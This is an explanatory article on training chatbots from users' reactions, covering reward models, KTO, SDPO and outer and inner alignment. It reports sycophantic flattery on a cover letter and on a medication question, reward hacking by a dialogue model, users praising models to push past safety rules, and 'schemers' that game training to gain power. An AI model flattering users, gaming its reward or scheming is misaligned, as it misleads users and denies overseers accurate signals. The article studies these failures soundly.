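# Training chatbots on feedback from their users: alignment, harmful outputs and reward gaming

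## What counts as feedback from users, and why train on it?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model that its developer has trained further to give replies people find useful. For most of that further training, developers have relied on people they pay to compare and grade replies. Some developers also train on users' reactions to the finished product, such as the buttons they press, the emoji they leave, the corrections they type and whether they come back. *User feedback* is any such reaction that a developer records and uses in training, whether the user gave it on purpose or the developer inferred it from the user's behaviour.

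Suppose someone pastes a job application letter into a chatbot and asks whether it is ready to send. The chatbot answers that the letter is excellent, but it has missed that the second paragraph names the wrong company. The writer might press the thumbs-up, pick a heart emoji, type "thanks!", or reread the letter and reply "you missed that I named the wrong firm". They might also close the app without replying, or return the next day with another letter. A developer can log each of these reactions and turn it into a number used to train the next version of the chatbot, although only the correction shows that the chatbot made a mistake.

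### How a score changes a chatbot

A language model is a program that takes some text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. It writes by drawing a word according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers, the weights, which training adjusts. Since every word has a probability, every whole reply has one too. The chatbot therefore amounts to a rule that gives each possible reply *y* a probability π(*y* | *x*), where the context *x* is the conversation so far. Researchers call this rule the *policy*.

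Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. The policy produces a reply, the reply earns a number called the *reward*, r(*x*, *y*), and the training program shifts the weights so that high-scoring replies become more probable. The aim is to make the average reward as large as possible:

average reward in context *x* = Σ π(*y* | *x*) · r(*x*, *y*), summed over all replies *y*.

To put invented numbers on the letter example, suppose praise scores 0.9 on average, because most writers are pleased, and pointing out the wrong company scores 0.6. A policy that praises 70% of the time averages 0.81. One that praises 90% of the time averages 0.87, so training pushes the policy toward more praise, whatever the score was supposed to measure.

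A training run produces millions of replies, too many for people to score. Developers therefore have people score a sample of replies and use those scores to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict how a person would rate a new reply. The prediction serves as the reward. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (Zhang, 2025) describes the three steps of the standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The chatbot first learns to imitate good example replies, then a reward model learns people's preferences, and finally reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model rates highly.

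In ordinary RLHF, the feedback comes from *annotators*, who are paid, follow written guidelines, and usually pick the best of two or more replies to the same prompt. Users usually see only one reply, follow no guidelines, and want something from the reply. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, an account of work on Meta's chatbot, that annotators stand in poorly for a mass public whose goals and values differ from theirs. That criticism is fair but incomplete. A job applicant who asks for a cover letter knows exactly which job it is for but would like to hear that it is finished, whereas an annotator has time to check the letter for errors and has no stake in the answer.

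### What each reaction can reveal

Reactions differ in whether the user meant them as a verdict, how soon they arrive, and how much of the conversation they cover.

| Reaction | Deliberate or inferred | When it arrives | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up, thumbs-down, heart, stars | Deliberate | At once | One reply |
| "Thanks", praise, a correction, a rephrased request | Inferred from the wording | Next message | Usually one reply |
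| Asking for a different reply | Inferred | At once | One reply |
| Silence or leaving | Inferred | Within minutes | The last reply, or nothing at all |
| Length of the conversation | Inferred | At the end | The whole conversation |
| Returning the next day | Inferred | A day or more later | Everything so far |

Button presses, such as hearts, are easy to interpret but rare. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot receive a heart. Those messages are also not a representative sample, because they cluster in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people bond with the chatbot. Users often leave a heart as a warm way of saying goodbye.

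Asking users for ratings produces more of them, but most can be top marks. The Chai app, on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, requests a rating of one to four stars for 5% of replies. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, found that 84% of these ratings were four stars and under 2% were one star. A top mark given this often hardly separates good replies from passable ones. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on how long people chatted, while one that predicted three stars or more lengthened conversations by about 10%, because the useful information was in the rare low ratings.

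The absence of a reaction is even harder to interpret. Han and colleagues labelled every reply without a heart as zero, so replies that annoyed people got the same label as replies that people read and used without reacting. Li, Miller and colleagues had already noted a similar ambiguity in a 2016 experiment in *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop*, where a reward of zero could mean either a wrong answer or a missing reward.

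Users' next messages contain far more information. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labeled each user message in 109 real conversations as praise, one of four kinds of complaint, or neither. The complaints were rephrasing the request, saying that the reply was wrong, saying so and supplying the correction, and asking for missing information. In later turns, more than half of the users' messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. Only a correction tells a developer what was wrong. But developers first have to find the feedback, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that the researchers used for the search, caught only about 36% of the messages that contained it.

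Written praise from a user can mean that the model did good work or that the user got it to break its safety rules. In one of the two collections that Liu and colleagues studied, which came from a website where people test models against each other, the requests that drew praise were of lower quality than average. Many came from users who were trying to get round the model's safety rules and praised it to encourage it to go further. In the other collection, of everyday tasks, the requests that drew praise were the best ones.

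Data on users' behaviour over longer stretches is plentiful, because everyone either stays or leaves, but it is hard to tell what caused that behaviour. When the operators of Chai deliberately delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, though the replies were no worse. Whether a user returns the next day is closer to what a company cares about, but it is harder to link to a particular reply, because forty messages may have preceded it. Han and colleagues warn that signals this distant can be much harder for a reward model to predict.

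### Early systems

The idea is older than ChatGPT. Li and colleagues at Facebook built a bot that answered questions about films and learned from what its conversation partner said next. They first trained it on 1,000 questions with known answers, then had it answer 10,000 more while people commented on its answers. Training on the comments alone raised its accuracy from 33% to 43%, and adding a reward for every correct answer raised it only to 44%. However, the people commenting were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and they had the right answers in front of them, so today they would be called annotators playing the part of users.

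Microsoft's XiaoIce, a social chatbot launched in China in 2014, had hundreds of millions of users. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes conversation as a reinforcement-learning problem in which the reward is the expected number of turns per session, and reports an average of 23. In practice, the designers worked largely by trial and error. They built a component and ran an *A/B test*, which assigns users at random to one of two versions and compares their behaviour. People labelled by hand the dialogues used to train the model that chose among candidate replies, giving a zero to replies likely to end the conversation and a two to replies likely to keep it going, so users' turn counts affected that model only indirectly.

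The designers knew that turns were a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what they really wanted. A bland "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can prolong tonight's session but drive the user away for good, while a skill that books a ticket quickly shortens the session and earns trust. They therefore averaged turns over one to six months. This addresses the problem of bland replies, but it doesn't distinguish users who benefit from the habit of talking to the chatbot from those who don't. Zhou and colleagues present as a success a sample conversation with a man who, by the seventh week, was talking to XiaoIce almost every day.

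In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019), Hancock, Bordes and colleagues tried to make a chatbot collect its own training examples. It estimated from its partner's last message whether the partner was satisfied. If so, it stored the message as an example of how a person talks; if not, it asked, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and learned to predict the answer. When the bot had 20,000 ordinary training examples, adding this material raised its accuracy from 30% to 40% at picking the right reply out of twenty. With 131,000, the gain shrank to under two percentage points. The partners were again paid. Training the bot instead to imitate those of its *own* replies that seemed to have satisfied people made it less accurate, with a drop from 30% to 23% in the smaller setting.

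In the same year Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, used such signs as the reward. These included positive sentiment and the number of words in the person's messages, the length of the conversation, and laughter, measured by counting each "ha". People rated the chatbot trained on sentiment highest. The one trained on up and down votes did less well because people seldom voted, though the margins of error overlap. Some versions quickly exploited a part of the reward that favoured asking questions. Without a penalty for drifting away from normal language, they asked a question in every turn, in sentences that made little sense.

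By 2023 the company behind Chai was running experiments with user feedback on its customers. The chatbot drafted four replies to each message and a reward model picked the one to send, so the chatbot's own weights did not change. Irvine and colleagues tested three reward models against no reward model for thirty days, each on a separate group of new users. The model that predicted whether the user would write again lengthened conversations by 24% and raised the share of users still active on day 30 by 12%. The model that predicted whether the user would accept the reply without asking for another lengthened conversations by only 4% but raised that share by 25%. A model that combined the two predictions lengthened conversations by 17% and raised the share by 30%. The best signal for lengthening conversations is evidently not quite the best for bringing users back a month later, so a developer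 who chooses a signal is also choosing which outcome to favor.

### Why developers want it

The obvious reason to train on user feedback is cost. Irvine and colleagues point out that ordinary RLHF needs contractors to rank tens of thousands of replies for each system, whereas the Chai app had yielded 50 million partial conversations, already labelled by what the user did next. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) adds that free data would let a company train continuously. Companies can also keep collecting feedback as the model changes. Hancock and colleagues found that corrections from conversations with a freshly retrained bot helped it slightly more than the same number from conversations with its predecessor, since they addressed the mistakes it was still making.

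Users are also sometimes the only ones who know what they wanted. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took 1,000 real cases in which a user had complained about a reply, and had two models revise each reply with and without seeing the complaint. A third model judged whether the revision fixed the problem. Seeing the complaint raised the larger model's success rate from 70% to 89%, and the smaller model's from 26% to 53%. The comparison somewhat overstates the value of feedback, because a model that has read the complaint is bound to do better at answering it. The judge also agreed only weakly with human checkers on these cases.

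In a cleaner test, the researchers had a model plant a known error in replies, and the judge was reliable. Feedback raised the repair rate from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller one. But the feedback came from the model that had planted the error, so it was better informed than most users are. Together, the two tests are good evidence that corrections contain information that models cannot supply for themselves, though it is still unclear whether a heart or a thumbs-up does.

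A chatbot that learns from your reactions can also personalise its language and content for you. In the same study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that only 48% of the complaints would apply to everyone who asked the same question. As an example of the rest, they describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should have been vegan. That remark is useful to a chatbot that remembers this user, but it is an error in the training data of a model that serves everyone.

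Finally, user feedback correlates with whether people keep using a chatbot, which gives a company enough commercial reason to use it as a reward. Han and colleagues found that when the share of replies with a heart on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for first-day usage, but it cannot rule out that people who already like the product both leave hearts and return.

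These reasons all depend on treating the user's reaction as a measurement, but a reply can please, reassure or mislead the user who scores it. Training for a high score therefore gives a chatbot an incentive to influence the user as well as to do the task, which Williams and colleagues regard as the core of the problem.

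## How are users' reactions turned into a training signal?

Developers have four main ways to use logged reactions to update a chatbot's weights. They can train a model to predict the reaction and use its prediction as the reward, or use such predictions to pick good replies for the chatbot to imitate. They can also train the chatbot directly on single replies that users marked good or bad, or on the wording of the user's next message. These methods need different data and preserve different amounts of what the user meant.

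### Predicting the reaction

A classifier is a model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, here whether the user will react to reply *y* in conversation *x*. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta trains such classifiers for the chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The classifier reads *x* and *y* and produces a number *u*(*x*, *y*). The logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*), turns that number into a probability *p* between 0 and 1. Training then makes the *binary cross-entropy* as small as possible:

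loss = −[ *s* · log *p* + (1 − *s*) · log(1 − *p*) ], with *p* = σ(*u*(*x*, *y*)).

Here *s* is 1 if the user reacted and 0 if not, so only one of the two terms counts. If the user leaves a heart, the loss is −log *p*, which is 0.1 if the classifier predicted a 90% chance of a heart and 4.6 if it predicted a 1% chance.

A classifier is harder to train when the reaction it predicts is rare. If one reply in a thousand gets a heart, a classifier that predicts a 0.1% chance for every reply has an average loss of only about 0.008, even though it has learned nothing about which replies get hearts. Han and colleagues therefore built a training set of a million examples, 10% of them with hearts. This *upsampling* gives the classifier many more hearts to learn from, but it also inflates the predicted odds of a heart about a hundredfold. Without a correction, the scores can rank replies but do not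 give the true chance of a heart.

Nie and colleagues trained classifiers for five reactions: a further message within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. They kept only the further message and the thumbs-up, which gave the most reliable results. Annotators' comparisons remained the main reward because the users' signals were still noisy after heavy filtering.

Developers seldom want hearts alone, so they combine several scores in a weighted sum:

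R(*x*, *y*) = *w*₁ · helpfulness + *w*₂ · safety + *w*₃ · predicted reaction.

Han and colleagues set the first two weights to 0.7 and 0.3 and tried values from 0 to 0.3 for the third. In their version, each score had its own set of prompts; for example, the safety model scored replies to dangerous requests, while the heart model scored replies to messages from ordinary use. The weights therefore determined how much each set of prompts counted in training, and a reply rewarded for being likely to receive a heart did not also have to score well on helpfulness.

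If nothing held the policy back, training could push it into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

objective = average of R(*x*, *y*) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(*y* | *x*) · log[ π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*) ], summed over all replies *y*.

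π is the policy in training, π_ref is the model it started from, and β sets the price of moving away. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, give the policy that maximises this objective. It is the starting policy with each reply's probability multiplied by exp(R/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

In the job application letter example, suppose the chatbot has only two possible replies: praise, with a reward of 0.9, and the correction, with a reward of 0.6. A chatbot that starts out praising 70% of the time ends at 76% if β is 1 and at 98% if β is 0.1. A higher β makes the shift towards praise smaller, but the penalty never reverses it.

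### Keeping the best of several replies

*Rejection sampling* uses the same scores without reinforcement learning. In Nie and colleagues' procedure, the developer takes a prompt *x* from real traffic and has a model draft *k* replies, *y*₁ to *y*ₖ, which a reward model then scores. The developer keeps the highest-scoring reply if its score reaches a threshold τ, and otherwise drops the prompt. The chatbot is then trained to imitate the kept replies by lowering −log π(*y* | *x*) for each, which makes them more probable. Nie and colleagues rebuild the training set from recent traffic for every new version, and some of the drafts come from models larger than the one they deploy.

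This method can change a chatbot's behavior as much as reinforcement learning can. Suppose a chatbot praises the user's letter in 70% of its drafts, and praise always scores higher. If it writes four drafts for each letter, at least one will contain praise 99% of the time (1 − 0.3⁴ = 0.992). A chatbot that learned to imitate the winning drafts perfectly would therefore praise almost every letter after one round. Unlike the selection among drafts on the Chai app, this method also changes the chatbot's weights.

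### Learning from single verdicts

Imitating only the high-scoring replies leaves the low-scoring ones unused. Methods that compare good replies with bad ones use both, but most need pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred to the other, and users rarely provide these. The best known, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), trains the policy on such pairs without a reward model.

*Kahneman–Tversky optimisation* (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed, needs only single replies marked good or bad. Both methods start from the quantity

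*r* = log[ π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*) ],

which is positive if training has made the reply more probable and negative if it has made it less so. The DPO loss for a pair is −log σ(β(*r*_good − *r*_bad)). *SLIME* (2026), a later paper on preference training, writes the KTO loss case by case:

loss for a good reply = λ_D · [1 − σ(β(*r* − *z*₀))],

loss for a bad reply = λ_U · σ(β(*r* − *z*₀)).

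The reference point *z*₀ is the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one, so the method compares a reply's change in probability with how far the policy has moved overall. β controls how quickly the loss levels off, and λ_D and λ_U weight desirable and undesirable replies.

Before training, *r* and *z*₀ are both zero, so with all weights set to 1, every reply has a loss of 0.5. If training doubles the probability of a reply that got a thumbs-up, *r* rises to 0.69 and, with *z*₀ held at zero, the loss falls to 0.33. Doubling the probability of a reply that got a thumbs-down raises its loss to 0.67. Because σ flattens at both ends, replies whose probability has already changed a lot have little further effect.

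KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes against a reference point and weigh losses more heavily than gains, by a median factor of 2.25. More usefully for a developer, λ_D and λ_U can compensate for a surplus of good or bad verdicts. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, and that it could match DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. However, their main comparisons split existing preference pairs into separate good and bad replies, so they are evidence that training can work without pairs but don't show how well thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a live product would work. KTO also has no label for replies that drew no reaction, so a developer must either discard them or guess what users thought of them.

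### Finding verdicts in old conversations

Because button presses are scarce, some researchers search stored conversations for feedback that users put into words. Much of this research uses WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to search the 148,715 WildChat conversations of more than one turn for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision. About 12.8% of the conversations contained feedback, and dissatisfaction was more than twice as common as satisfaction. GPT-4 agreed with human checkers about as well as they agreed with each other, though only moderately on dissatisfaction.

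Shi and colleagues turned these conversations into 20,281 preference pairs. In each pair, the rejected reply was the one the user had complained about. GPT-4 summarised what the user seemed to want, such as shorter answers, and wrote the preferred reply to match. Because some users want harmful things, its instructions also asked for a safe reply. Users never saw the preferred replies, so each pair combines a real complaint with a model's guess at what would have resolved it. GPT-4 also judged a sample of the pairs, and rated its own reply as better suited to the user's stated wishes in a little over 70% of cases. The researchers still kept all the GPT-4 pairs, but filtered those from smaller models.

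In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) instead used WildChat to train a reward model. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no opinion of the chatbot's reply, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. To get more positive examples, they counted a relevant follow-up question as mild approval, which is plausible unless the user asked out of confusion. They dropped the remaining neutral messages and kept about 186,000 replies, each labelled from 1 (rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction).

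Their model extends the classifier from one yes-or-no question to three: whether the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The loss is the sum of three binary cross-entropies, and the score is

R(*x*, *y*) = 1 + P(label > 1) + P(label > 2) + P(label > 3).

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reply scores 2.6. This method, *ordinal regression*, uses the order of the labels without assuming that they are equally spaced.

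A small number of wrong labels had a large effect. Users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request, and Peng and colleagues found and corrected the labels on 572 such complaints, about 0.3% of the data. On test questions where refusing was right, the smaller of their two reward models scored the refusal higher 90.4% of the time with the corrections and 28.5% without them. The corrections also made the model worse on harmless requests, where it scored the helpful reply higher 72.0% of the time with them and 97.0% without.

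Peng and colleagues then used the larger reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The chatbot wrote eight replies to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring replies formed a DPO pair. The chatbot's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 with a conventional reward model. When the researchers generated all the replies before training began, the average rose only to 58.6, so the scores were evidently most useful when applied to the chatbot's current output.

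### Learning from the next message itself

A score from 1 to 4 discards most of what a complaint contains. "You named the wrong firm" and "this is too long" might both become a 2, although they call for different changes to different words. Instead of a score, *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a chatbot can often correct its answer after reading the complaint.

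Call the conversation so far *x*, the reply *y* and the user's next message *o*. A reply consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and *y*ᵢ is the *i*-th of them. After the user has written *o*, the program runs the same model over the same reply twice. The first time, the model has only *x* to go on. The second time, the prompt also contains *o*, described as a future message from the user that should guide the answer. For every token the program computes

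Aᵢ = log[ π(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *o*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎) / π(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎) ],

where *y*₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the reply before that token. If the user's message makes a token less probable, Aᵢ is negative and training lowers the token's probability. If the message makes it more probable, Aᵢ is positive and training raises it. The chatbot thus learns to answer from the start as it would have answered with the complaint in view. The researchers call this *self-distillation policy optimisation* (SDPO), distillation being the usual term for training one model to match another's probabilities.

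In the paper's example, a user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The chatbot answers yes but adds that water is wet, and the user objects that they had asked for YES or NO only. As an illustration with invented numbers, if the probability of the word "YES" rises from 0.70 before the complaint to 0.75 after it, the log-ratio is +0.07 and training barely changes that word's probability. If the probability of the comma that begins the unwanted explanation drops from 0.60 to 0.03, the log-ratio is −3.0 and training makes the comma much less likely. A thumbs-down would have given the whole reply a single negative score, including the correct "YES".

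If the follow-up has nothing to do with the reply, the two sets of probabilities should be nearly the same. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this with a user who asks for an email and then asks for 27 × 4. The log-ratios for the email are close to zero, so the change of subject has almost no effect on the chatbot's training.

The main experiment used about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, which contained roughly 50,000 chatbot replies with a follow-up from the user. The replies came from older OpenAI models, so the chatbots in training learned from other models' mistakes. The table gives results for two sizes of Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard use another model as the judge, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

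| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard, maths and coding | ArenaHard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B after WildFeedback | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B after random WildChat | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-4B after WildFeedback | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 58.0 |

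The larger model improved modestly on everything. The smaller one gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, but its score on ArenaHard's maths and coding problems fell from 9.0 to 7.8. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models interpret follow-ups less reliably. When the researchers trained on conversations drawn at random from WildChat, most of the larger model's gains shrank and its maths and coding score fell slightly. They report no margins of error for these scores, so differences of a point or less are weak evidence either way. The follow-ups clearly mattered, though, because the smaller model's AlpacaEval score halved to 18.9 when they trained it only to imitate the logged replies.

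They also work out when SDPO would maximise the user's *hidden reward* *r*(*x*, *y*), meaning how much the user really values the reply. The argument rests on two assumptions. First, the user picks the next message according to

p(*o* | *x*, *y*) = p(*o* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*, *o*)) / Z(*x*, *y*).

Here p(*o* | *x*) is the probability of the message *o* regardless of the reply, *r*(*x*, *y*, *o*) is the reward to the user when *o* follows *y*, and Z(*x*, *y*) makes the probabilities add up to one. Second, a model given *o* must update its probabilities by Bayes' rule, so that π(*y* | *x*, *o*) is proportional to π(*y* | *x*) · p(*o* | *x*, *y*). The log-ratio for the whole reply is then *r*(*x*, *y*, *o*) − log Z(*x*, *y*). Its average over the messages the user might send is *r*(*x*, *y*) − log Z(*x*, *y*), where *r*(*x*, *y*) is the average of *r*(*x*, *y*, *o*).

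Kleine Buening and colleagues call these assumptions idealised, and the result is weaker than it looks. Z depends on the reply, so it cannot be ignored as a constant. If a reply would please the user equally whatever they wrote next, log Z equals the reward and the signal disappears. In the YES-or-NO example, strict Bayesian updating would wrongly make the long answer *more* probable, because the complaint is good evidence that the answer was too long. SDPO works there because the model treats the complaint as an instruction. The case for the method therefore rests much more on the benchmarks than on the derivation.

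### What a follow-up should change

SDPO uses each follow-up as a whole, although one message can contain several kinds of feedback. Suppose the user with the application letter replies, "You missed the wrong company name. Put your comments in a table. And what's a good film for tonight?" The chatbot should always catch a wrong company name. It should use a table only for some requests, and it should learn nothing about letters from the question about films.

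*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into training. A model splits each follow-up into parts and compares each part with the original request. A part is a *Fix* if it calls for a feature that every fully adequate reply would have, and a *Spec*, short for condition-specific refinement, if only some adequate replies would have it. Anything irrelevant, contradictory or unclear is *Null*, and the chatbot does not learn from it. Only a Fix justifies changing how the chatbot answers everyone. When Qwen3-8B sorted real follow-ups in the data behind WildReward, 19% of the parts were Fixes, 43% were Specs and 38% were Null.

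The chatbot then gets two small sets of extra weights, called the Generalist and the Specialist. The Generalist learns from the Fixes by a version of SDPO, with a KL penalty that keeps its other behaviour close to the original. The Specialist learns from the Specs. It takes the request and the Generalist's draft as input, and either leaves the draft alone or specifies a particular change. In tests on Ministral3-14B, an open model from Mistral, training the Generalist on both kinds of feedback lowered the IFEval score from 69.7 to 67.6. Training the Specialist without examples of drafts it should leave alone lowered the score to 57.6, which suggests that unnecessary changes can do more harm than missing a preference.

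The quality of the sorting depends on the model that does it, and real feedback is harder to use than the simulated feedback common in this research. Li and colleagues had another model check whether feedback was relevant, identified a problem, and was specific enough to act on. Feedback from simulated users passed these checks on 97.0% of tasks, compared with 50.4% for feedback from real users. Kleine Buening and colleagues also found that a chatbot adapted to a user's tastes within about 50 exchanges, but a model both played the user and judged the outcome, so the result may not hold for real users.

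### Choosing which reaction to reward

Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, compared different rewards under the same learning method, using a small talking robot that gave directions in a Japanese shopping mall. Over 12 days and more than 1,400 encounters, the robot chose among six ways of speaking: slow, normal or fast, each either concise or detailed. Its language model never changed. The robot counted each style's successes and failures and used the successful styles more often, while still trying the less tested ones.

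The researchers ran this procedure with three definitions of success. When success meant a user rating of at least six out of seven, the robot came to favour normal speed, and the normal-speed, concise style succeeded most often, at 63.3%. When success meant that the conversation ended with a goodbye or thanks, the same style again had the highest success rate, at 39.2%. When success meant at least two exchanges, the most successful styles were slow and concise (59.6%) and fast and detailed (59.8%).

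Some of these gaps are too small to mean much, and the three trials ran partly on different days and floors. The clearest case is the fast, detailed style, which kept people talking in 70 of 117 encounters under the last definition. Under the goodbye definition, it failed all eight times the robot tried it, and the robot almost stopped using it.

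## What would it mean for such a chatbot to be aligned?

In the shopping-mall experiment, none of the three definitions of success recorded whether the visitor found the right shop, so a robot could score well on all of them while sending people to the wrong floor. Alignment researchers call such a fault in the reward *outer misalignment*. In *inner misalignment*, the reward is sound but the robot learns the wrong goal, such as a habit that merely accompanied success in training.

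The terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" come from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call the quantity that training is meant to increase the *base objective*, which for a chatbot trained on users' reactions is the reward. Training might also produce a model that itself searches for actions that do well by some objective, which they call the *mesa-objective*. Outer alignment means closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intended, and inner alignment means closing the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective.

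It is unclear whether a chatbot carries out a search of this kind when it writes a reply, so a looser version is more useful. A reward is outer aligned if a model that fully maximised it would do what the designers want. A model is inner aligned if it pursues what the designers meant the reward to teach. A model can pursue something in this sense without wanting it or planning for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) requires only that the model's behaviour in some setting can be viewed as performing a particular task well.

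### From the user's good to the model's goal

Suppose someone with epilepsy has had no seizures for two years. Their tablets make them drowsy, and they ask a chatbot whether they can stop taking them. Stopping suddenly can bring the seizures back, so doctors who agree to end the treatment usually lower the dose over months. The patient is hoping for a yes. Between their good and the chatbot's behaviour lie several steps:

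1. What is good for the user and for other people. Here that means no seizures, less drowsiness, and no accident if the patient drives.
2. What the user would judge good on reflection, knowing the risks and having had time to weigh them.
3. The reaction the user gives now, perhaps a thumbs-up for a reply that says yes.
4. The reward model's prediction of that reaction, which serves as the reward.
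5. What the trained chatbot has come to pursue.

Each item stands in for the one above it, and each substitution can go wrong. Even a well-informed patient might accept a risk of seizures that other drivers on the road would not want them to take. The patient reacts within a minute, but a seizure might come weeks later. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, describes a further distortion, in which people's rewards reflect their beliefs about how to reach their goals as well as the goals themselves. This patient wants to feel awake and believes stopping the tablets is the way to do it. A thumbs-up for "yes, stop" records that belief, although a lower dose or a different drug might serve the patient better.

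The reward model adds errors of its own, because it learned from other people's reactions to other replies. It may have learned that warm, neatly formatted replies tend to get hearts. Every step up to the reward model's score concerns outer alignment, and only the last step concerns inner alignment. Both can fail in the same chatbot, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, so fixing the reward does not guarantee a good chatbot.

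### Whose good counts

Hubinger and colleagues define outer alignment by whether the reward matches the programmers' intentions, not whether those intentions are good. A reward for daily visits is therefore outer aligned if the company wanted daily visits, even if many users would be better off closing the app.

The operator's interests can be legitimate. A pharmacy may reasonably want its chatbot to pass every question about doses to a pharmacist, even though users would prefer an immediate answer. But people outside the conversation have no contract with the operator and no way to rate the chatbot's answers. Shah and colleagues give an example from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on annotators' preferences. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the model suggested switching bar codes and bribing or threatening an employee. A user who wanted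 such advice might well give it a thumbs-up, but the shop's staff would have no say.

Collecting more feedback from users doesn't solve this, because even a million ratings would include none from the shop's staff or from the drivers who share the road with the epilepsy patient. A reward built only from users' reactions protects other people only as far as users care about them. Developers can add a separate safety score, as Han and colleagues did at Meta, but then the developer decides how much weight to give those people's interests. Anyone who calls a chatbot aligned therefore needs to say whom it is aligned with.

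### Four chatbots that look alike in training

The table gives the replies of four hypothetical chatbots that had the same training but pursue different goals. They are replying to the drowsy patient and to another patient whose doctor has just told them to stop the tablets at once because of a dangerous rash.

| What the chatbot pursues | Reply to the drowsy patient | Reply to the patient with the rash |
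|---|---|---|
| The user's good | Don't stop suddenly. Ask your doctor about a lower dose or another drug, and don't drive while drowsy. | Do as your doctor told you, and ask today what you should take instead. |
| The user's present approval | Two years is a real achievement, and you know your body best. Stopping sounds reasonable. | What a relief to be rid of them! (It leaves out the risk of seizures.) |
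| The reward model's score | A long, warm answer with headings and a list of pros and cons, which never settles the question. | The same format, with the urgent point halfway down. |
| Phrases that used to earn a reward | Always talk to your doctor before changing your medication. | Always talk to your doctor before changing your medication. |

In an easier case, a patient who is content with the tablets asks whether stopping them suddenly would be dangerous. All four chatbots can answer that it might be, and that the patient should speak to a doctor first. The answer is correct, the patient approves of it, the reward model scores it highly, and the wording is familiar. If most training conversations are like this one, all four chatbots earn about the same reward, so training does little to favour one over another.

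Harder cases separate these chatbots, though no single case separates them all. The chatbot that repeats old phrases gives the drowsy patient sound advice by luck. A tester who tried only that question would pass it and miss its fault, which appears when the doctor has already given advice.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that several rival accounts of AI systems' motivations are compatible with behaviour that earns a high reward. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, distinguishes "fitness-seekers", which aim at reward or something close to it; "kludges", which are patchworks of habits that were rewarded in training, such as saying sycophantic things; and "schemers", which do what training rewards so that they can later gain power for some other purpose.

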